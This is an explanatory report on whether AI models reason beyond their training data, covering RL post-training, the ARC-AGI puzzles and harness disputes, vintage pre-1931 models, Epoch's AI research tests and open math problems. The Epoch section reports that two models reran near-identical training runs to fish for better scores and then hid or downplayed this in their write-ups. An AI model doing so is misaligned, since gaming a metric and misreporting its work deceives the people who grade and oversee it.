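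Yuan and colleagues reply in their blog post that the conclusion holds only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k, which leaves little room for a trained model to solve anything new. In the DELTA result, the score with 128 attempts rose from 0% to 100%, a direct counterexample to a general limit. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, add that pass@k hides what a model has learned. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 with $(5+7)\times3$. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and used arrangements of operations that it had not practised, though it remained unreliable on some of them.

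*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that a different procedure can avoid the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. The procedure uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher with both one attempt and 256 attempts. Because a teacher supplied some of the reasoning, these results aren't evidence that models can learn to reason from reward alone.

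The two sets of results can be reconciled, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. If the base model already solves a problem occasionally, training makes that solution more common, which is what Yue and colleagues observed. If the base model never solves it, a pass-or-fail reward has no effect, and progress depends on partial credit, easier problems or a teacher. With such help, a model can gradually learn a solution that it would almost never have produced at the start, even if it already knew most of the steps.

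Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can tell which attempt is right, so making it reliable is a real improvement. That improvement is weaker support for the R1 claim, though, because the model could already produce the reasoning after pretraining. Settling the question for a particular model requires access to its base version and a record of its training tasks. The experiments here met those conditions because they used open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, but outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial models.

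## The ARC-AGI puzzles, built to be new to every model

Outsiders can't check what a leading commercial model was trained on, but they can test it on unpublished problems. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet released a set of visual puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Two more versions have followed. Every leading model scored below 1% on the latest, ARC-AGI-3, when it appeared in March 2026, but by September one had scored 99.9%. The low scores were partly due to test software that made the models lose track of their reasoning, and the high scores may be partly due to training on similar puzzles.

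Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by how good it is at any one task. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. A test of playing strength would rank them equally, but the first will probably do better at the next unfamiliar game. With enough data, a developer can train a program to be highly skilled at almost any known task. A test of learning efficiency therefore needs tasks that developers can't prepare for and that give the solver very little to learn from.

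### Grids, harder grids and games

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

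In a made-up task in the style of ARC-AGI-1, the first grid of each example pair contains several outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow. The solver then gets a new grid with different outlines and has to fill the closed ones with yellow.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one task or includes symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. For example, a strip along the edge might pair each colour with a number of holes. The solver would remove every shape that touches the border, then paint each remaining shape the colour that matches its number of holes. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the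 tests and an annual competition.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a made-up game, one key might slide a blue block until it hits a wall, clicking on a grey cell might add or remove a wall there, and the level might end when the block reaches a marked corner. The player has to discover these rules by trying things, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Random key presses should almost never win, except on the easy first level. In the real game ls20, they win the first level once in 355 tries.

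The foundation keeps some of the tasks in each version hidden. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones, and ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games of each kind. To test a commercial model, the foundation sends the semi-private tasks to the company's servers, where they could leak. It reserves the fully private tasks for the competition, in which entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-3 also has 25 public games, but they are easier than the hidden ones and share few of their mechanics. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

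### What a score of 100% means

The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of these tasks. This means that every task is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. ARC-AGI-2 has a similar rule. For ARC-AGI-1, two people tried the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them.

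ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. If that person needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky exploit on one level from dominating the result.

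Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, level $l$ has weight $l$, and a model that completes the first $k$ levels scores

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Suppose a model takes as many actions as the human figure on the first of five levels, takes twice as many on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is $(1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times0.25)/15$, or 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. The first term in the formula would have limited its score to 40% even if it had used very few actions. The overall score is the average across all games.

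Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, so a score of 100% represents typical performance among those who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI models can reason well only in fields their training data covers, while human reasoning has no such limit. They thought this could explain successes such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, since mathematics has plenty of training text and answers that a program can check. If they are right, models should do badly at games unlike anything in their training data.

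In March, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores this low mean that the models left levels unfinished, not just that they played slowly. The ARC Prize Foundation stopped a model once it had taken five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it completed earned at least about 4%. The best of the four, at 0.5%, therefore completed levels worth at most about an eighth of the total weight. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models did no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

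The scores then rose quickly. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those the foundation announced on 4 December come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while a provider adapter uses the company's own system for preserving a model's reasoning between moves.

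| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the runs with the adapter, because a model that efficient on nearly every level would score far above 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. Random actions would not produce such results, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes wasted moves.

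The sceptics' prediction therefore held for a few months and then failed on a test they had built themselves. They could reply that the newer models had trained on large numbers of similar games, and the companies have not published enough about their training data to rule that out. But the sceptics would then be making a much narrower claim than their original one, because they would be accepting that a model can learn to work out the rules of a game it has never seen from a few dozen moves.

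Progress on the older puzzles was slower at first. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best entry scored 53.5%, helped by test-time training, in which a network keeps learning from the examples in each new task. The winning score fell to 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

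### The harness dispute

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's engineers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The engineers looked at its attempts and found two problems with the official harness.

1. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
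2. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. In a long game, the model lost its early observations too.

OpenAI changed two general API settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

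OpenAI had an interest in this result, and it ran the test itself on the easier public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the Opus figure appears to come from the hidden games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had done much worse than on the public ones. The comparison between the two companies is therefore unreliable. The comparison between OpenAI's two harnesses is more reliable because both used the same model and games. The foundation's September tests found an even larger difference of 37 points for GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games.

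The *ARC-AGI-3* report defends the foundation's simple harness by arguing that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that a clever harness may measure its designer's intelligence instead of the model's. To support this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A harness from Duke University let the model search its own history by writing code, and raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

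The foundation concluded that harnesses built for known games don't carry over to new ones. BP35 supports that conclusion, but the harness did carry over to at least one game, TR87, that was not among the three the researchers had worked with. The result also shows that a model that officially scored 0.5% in March could master some of these games if it could look up what it had already seen.

The Decoder reports that Chollet, replying to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, even if different companies use different ones, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction seems sensible, because retaining a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the human testers could all remember what they had been thinking a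 moment earlier.

The low scores measured how well a model could play if it kept only its moves and some short notes. This is a real ability, but it differs from the ability to work out unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort help to separate the two. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium to maximum. Much of the extra thinking in the standard runs probably went into working out again what the model had already concluded.

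The harness accounts for only part of the results. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Scores with the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months. The foundation may have changed the harness somewhat in that time. In March it carried the model's whole reply forward to the next turn, and by September it was described as carrying forward notes that the model chooses to keep. But each version let a model write down what it had learned, and later models evidently made much better use of this. The standard harness also still separates models that score about the same with their adapters. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are 2.5 points apart with their adapters and 20.5 points apart without them.

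Discarding a model's reasoning makes the model less likely to pass, even if it has a general procedure. By the logic of the Bayesian example at the start of this report, a failure under those conditions is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is missing. A pass is more impressive for the same reason, provided that the games really were new.

### How new the puzzles still are

Chollet and colleagues worried that models had become too familiar with the ARC-AGI format. The tasks reach a language model as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

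This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material. It is much weaker evidence that the material raised the scores, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much such familiarity helped, or whether the developers intended it.

A developer could go much further without seeing any hidden tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a loop in which a model invents new tasks in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such tasks, the model would meet a hidden ARC-AGI-2 task as a new item from a range it had already practised, much like the unseen half of MuSR after training on reworded copies of the other half. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, though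 the colour code is the only specific evidence it gives.

Systems can do well on these puzzles through specialized training. The winner of the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, though it is not a general reasoner. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network, by searching for short programs that fit the examples. A good score therefore shows that a system can find rules of this kind, but not that it can do anything else.

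ARC-AGI-3 guards against this better than its predecessors did. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, and the two groups were alike. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games far outnumber the public ones and differ from them by design, and the official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games. To show why, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

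Repeated attempts can also inflate scores on a public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. The team reran every game that scored below 80, using a second model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. If a system finishes a game half the time, keeping the better of two independent runs raises its success rate to 75% with no change in ability. Reruns can't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13% to 95%, but a high score on public games doesn't show that a harness built and tuned while they were public would do as well on new ones.

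Hidden games can also become less reliable with use. The foundation has tested models from several companies on the same 55 semi-private games, and each test has sent those games through a company's servers. Nobody has reported a leak. A company could also train on its own games that resemble the public ones, which would be legal and hard to detect. The foundation says it tries to discount such targeted preparation "to the extent possible", but it can't do so precisely without access to training data.

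Competition entries run offline, which avoids the risk of leaks, but entrants prepare specifically for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model tests hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files for later use. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, although nobody had trained the model's parameters on the test games. This suggests that an open model on a single graphics card can learn most of these games as it plays, at least when it has a well-designed way to keep notes. Entrants could see their public leaderboard scores and adjust their systems, so this score is less reliable than Tufa Labs' 72.56% in the final results.

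Together, the hidden games, the offline results and the small number of moves make it unlikely that models are recalling solutions to particular games. They may well be using a general skill at exploring grid games that they learned in training. Whether using that skill counts as reasoning outside the training distribution depends on how broadly one defines the distribution, and for commercial models only the developers have the information to define it.

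### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to release a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe the aim as open-ended innovation. This would be a larger change than the move from grids to games. In the first three versions, a designer wrote the rule and the solver had to recover it, so a program could check the answer. To test invention, the designers will need a way to score solutions they haven't thought of themselves.

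## Models with a known cutoff date, and methods kept from the model

Hidden puzzles stay new to a model only if nobody leaks them. A cutoff date can give a firmer guarantee, because a model can't have trained on a problem written after its training data was collected. But outsiders need to know the actual date, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports.

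### Contests held after the cutoff

Annual contests provide new problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The models could not have memorized the solutions, because nobody had published any.

However, a problem can be new without being unusual. The olympiad has covered the same four areas for decades (algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory), and thousands of past problems are online with full solutions. Students prepare by working through them, and models in effect do the same. A new olympiad problem is therefore close to an in-distribution item, like those in the unseen half of MuSR. Olympiad problems vary much more than MuSR's, since two geometry problems can need quite different ideas, so solving five of six still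 takes considerable skill. But the date only rules out recall of the answer, and doesn't show that the skill would carry over to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

An experimenter who relies on date alone to get further from the training data needs a gap after the cutoff long enough for whole new subjects to appear. Waiting for such a gap would take decades, so some researchers have set the cutoff earlier instead.

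### Models trained only on old text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. According to Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, the current cutoff for the US public domain. GPT-1900, by the researcher Michael Hla, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens.

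Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, and trained it on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from scanned books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, all of which could carry later information. They also built their own tokenizer, because a modern one has modern words in its vocabulary.

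Teaching such a model to follow instructions can also expose it to later knowledge, because the example answers usually come from living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues took their answers from pre-1913 documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions for those answers, and people then checked the questions for later knowledge.

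They tested the cutoff in two ways, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. First, they measured how improbable the model found a description of each event, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{\text{total loss on the description}}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}.$$

For TypewriterLM and other vintage models, this number began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, but for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat. The models then answered questions about 1,744 of the events. A strict grade required the right year and correct information beyond what was in the question, while a relaxed grade required only the information. The table gives percentages for the instruction-tuned models.

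| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low figures for later events probably understate the leak, because the models also fail on most of the earlier events, which their training text should cover. On the relaxed grade, TypewriterLM answered correctly for about a fifth of the earlier events. If its success rate is the same for leaked events, its training text covers about 3% of the later ones. The true share could be higher, since a model is less likely to learn about an event from a stray mention than from hundreds of books, or lower, since some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

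Text from after the cutoff has certainly leaked into some models' training data. Luo and colleagues traced one answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and another about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes of long-running series, which the library had dated by the year each series began. Talkie-1930 correctly named who was US president in 1936. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a more strictly filtered version of GPT-1900, the standard version's data includes some text from after 1900.

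Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had more trouble with classical Chinese because the open collections have no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names that stopped at the one current in 1840, it continued with the next, which began in 1851. Liu then redated the books and trained a new model, whose surprisal for events after 1840 rose by 38% relative to a modern model. But a search of the new corpus found at least four books that seem to be later than 1840, and none of Liu's tests on the model had revealed them. A model can therefore pass these checks even if its training data contains later text.

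### Can they work out what came later?

The most direct attempt uses GPT-1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that Hla removed references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics from the model's training data. The version described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was then trained by reinforcement learning on evidence that troubled physicists around 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It had to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for the evidence. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

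The figure of 0.58 should not be read as more than half of the way to quantum theory. Seeing why an old theory fails comes before finding a new one, and the experimenter has already done part of the work by choosing the observations that turned out to matter. Modern knowledge may also have entered after pretraining, because GPT-1900's instruction tuning used answers that modern models had written freely. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, whose data extends to Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops before special relativity.

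Easier tests measure these models' basic abilities. Luo and colleagues gave several of them ARC's school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag's commonsense completions. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
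| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM's 27.9% on ARC Challenge as showing "nontrivial reasoning capability", which seems generous for a score three points above guessing. Talkie-1930's 55.8% on the easier questions is more impressive, because no modern school test can have helped it. But books covered much of school science well before 1931, so the score is little evidence of whether the model could derive later discoveries.

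Wording also affects these scores. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite some HellaSwag items in the prose of the 1800s, changing "baking cookies" to baking biscuits at the hearth, for example. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Unfamiliar wording therefore accounts for part of a vintage model's low score on a modern test, and it also lowers a modern model's score on a test written in older prose.

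### General relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In another version, reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the system would know only the science of 1901 and have to produce the results of Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

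A system with the knowledge of 1911 would already have much of the groundwork for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The system would still have to identify gravity with the curvature of spacetime and find equations that relate the curvature to matter.

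Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't take this step. The paper distinguishes deduction, which derives consequences from premises, from induction, which finds general rules in many observations. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and deduction can't supply its own premises, so the theory needed a third operation, abduction, which proposes a new explanation. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of abduction, although they could plausibly do the deduction that follows it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument about Max Planck's 1900 hypothesis that energy comes in fixed amounts, which required more than finding a pattern in the measurements and deriving its consequences.

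These arguments describe the discoveries well, but they don't show that a model can't propose premises. A system could generate many candidate premises, most of them bad, and use deduction and the available data to eliminate the bad ones. Hassabis's test would be one way to find out whether a model would ever generate the right one.

The answer would be informative only if the system passed, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system with a general ability to reason passes 1% of the time and one without it passes 0.01% of the time. If the probability of general reasoning was 50% beforehand, a pass raises it to 99%, while a failure lowers it only to about 49.8%. Even a 1% chance that a leaked account of the theory would let either system pass would make a pass only about twice as likely with general reasoning as without it,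 rather than a hundred times as likely.

Today's vintage models would fail Hassabis's test for reasons unrelated to any missing "jump". They are small and have little training data. GPT-2 XL has about a fifth as many parameters as TypewriterLM but beats it on ARC Easy and HellaSwag, so size alone doesn't explain the weakness. The supply of old text is limited, and scanning errors spoil some of it. TypewriterLM's corpus is also only in English, although Planck and Einstein published mainly in German, and Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of its tokens. A model trained on this corpus doesn't have the knowledge of 1911 in the sense Hassabis intends.

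A comparison model of the same size can separate some of these causes. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested Talkie-1930 and Talkie web, which both have 13 billion parameters, on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. When the models had to pick the missing words in a passage, by the probability they gave to each option, Talkie-1930 scored 39.5% and Talkie web 18.2%. So training on old text gives a model an advantage on questions from that period. But models trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones when they had to write their answers freely, as they would to derive a theory.

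A more practical first step would be to give a vintage model physics problems from its own period that can be solved with methods in its training text. If it can't solve those, its failure on relativity can't be used to judge its ability to invent.

### A training method the models hadn't seen

A leading modern model doesn't have these handicaps, but its cutoff is recent, so the discovery used to test it has to be recent too. The research group Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training language models in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Its inventors published it in January 2026, too late to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

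Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared only the size of the improvement, so a model didn't have to rediscover SDPO. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

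Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. But its technique slowed training. At equal running time, and without the part of the gain that came from repeating runs, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless technique's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs only "to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs and Fable 5's gave them just a brief mention,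 so a grader who trusted the write-ups would have recorded two inventions.

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account never mentioned the method, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

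If models that know the method can't make it work as well as its inventors did, Sol and Fable 5 might have had a good idea and still scored badly. Their low scores show that they couldn't complete a research project of this kind, but not whether they failed at the invention or the engineering. The test also covers only one method, and there is no figure for how often human researchers would match SDPO on the same budget. Most would probably fail, because SDPO was chosen for having worked and few training methods are as good. Epoch plans to repeat the test with other methods, but it will have to do so quickly, because each method stays unknown to models only until the next generation.

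### Epoch's own work

Epoch also tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior researcher, Anson Ho, had models attempt parts of his job, and they failed every task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the grading criteria on a larger collection of tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

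Out-of-distribution tests are used to find gaps like the one between those models' benchmark rankings and their work, but the cause of this gap is harder to identify. The tasks differ from benchmark questions in several ways at once, since they require a model to gather context, use tools and satisfy a colleague's judgment. A model that plans a research project badly may have reasoned poorly, or it may not have found out what people in the organization already knew.

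## Open mathematical problems as tests with no known answer

Epoch's researchers withheld a method that people had already invented. An unsolved mathematical problem is a stricter test, because a model has no solution to recall. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) contrasts such problems with olympiad questions, which are hard puzzles with known answers. In 2026, language models solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. These solutions are the best evidence so far that models can reason beyond their training examples, although how far beyond is less clear.

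A problem can also look open when it isn't. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in published papers. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash to the announcement. The same mistake is unlikely with a famous problem, because specialists would know if someone had solved it.

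### What a computer-checked proof certifies

An open problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the proof itself. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, reduces this bottleneck. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) points out that other people can export the proof and check it independently, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

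Lean checks only the theorem as written in code. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that experts still have to confirm that this is the theorem they meant. Suppose someone sets out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly says "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a proof of the altered theorem, which is trivial because any even number $n$ is $1+(n-1)$. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's shared library, so checkers had a version written before anyone had a proof.

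A proof that passes Lean's check is very unlikely to contain a logical error. The check doesn't show whether the ideas in the proof are new, or whether they came from a person or a model.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

In July 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. It states that one can choose loops in a graph so that every edge belongs to exactly two of them, provided no edge is the only link between two parts of the graph. A loop that crossed such an edge could not return. A triangular pyramid is an easy case because each edge borders two faces, so the outlines of the four faces are the required loops.

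People chose the problem and wrote the prompt. They instructed the model to share the work among up to 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the effort. The people therefore seem to have supplied little of the mathematics.

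The proof is short, and Howlett reports that it needed surprisingly few new ideas. It combines previously tried methods and gets somewhat more out of them. Sutherland suggests that experts spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and expects models to find more "easy" solutions to supposedly hard problems. If that is right, how long a problem stayed open is a poor guide to how much reasoning its solution required.

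### Four thousand problems in October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The table combines these totals with percentages from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

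| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Solved completely | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | About 100 | 2.5% |

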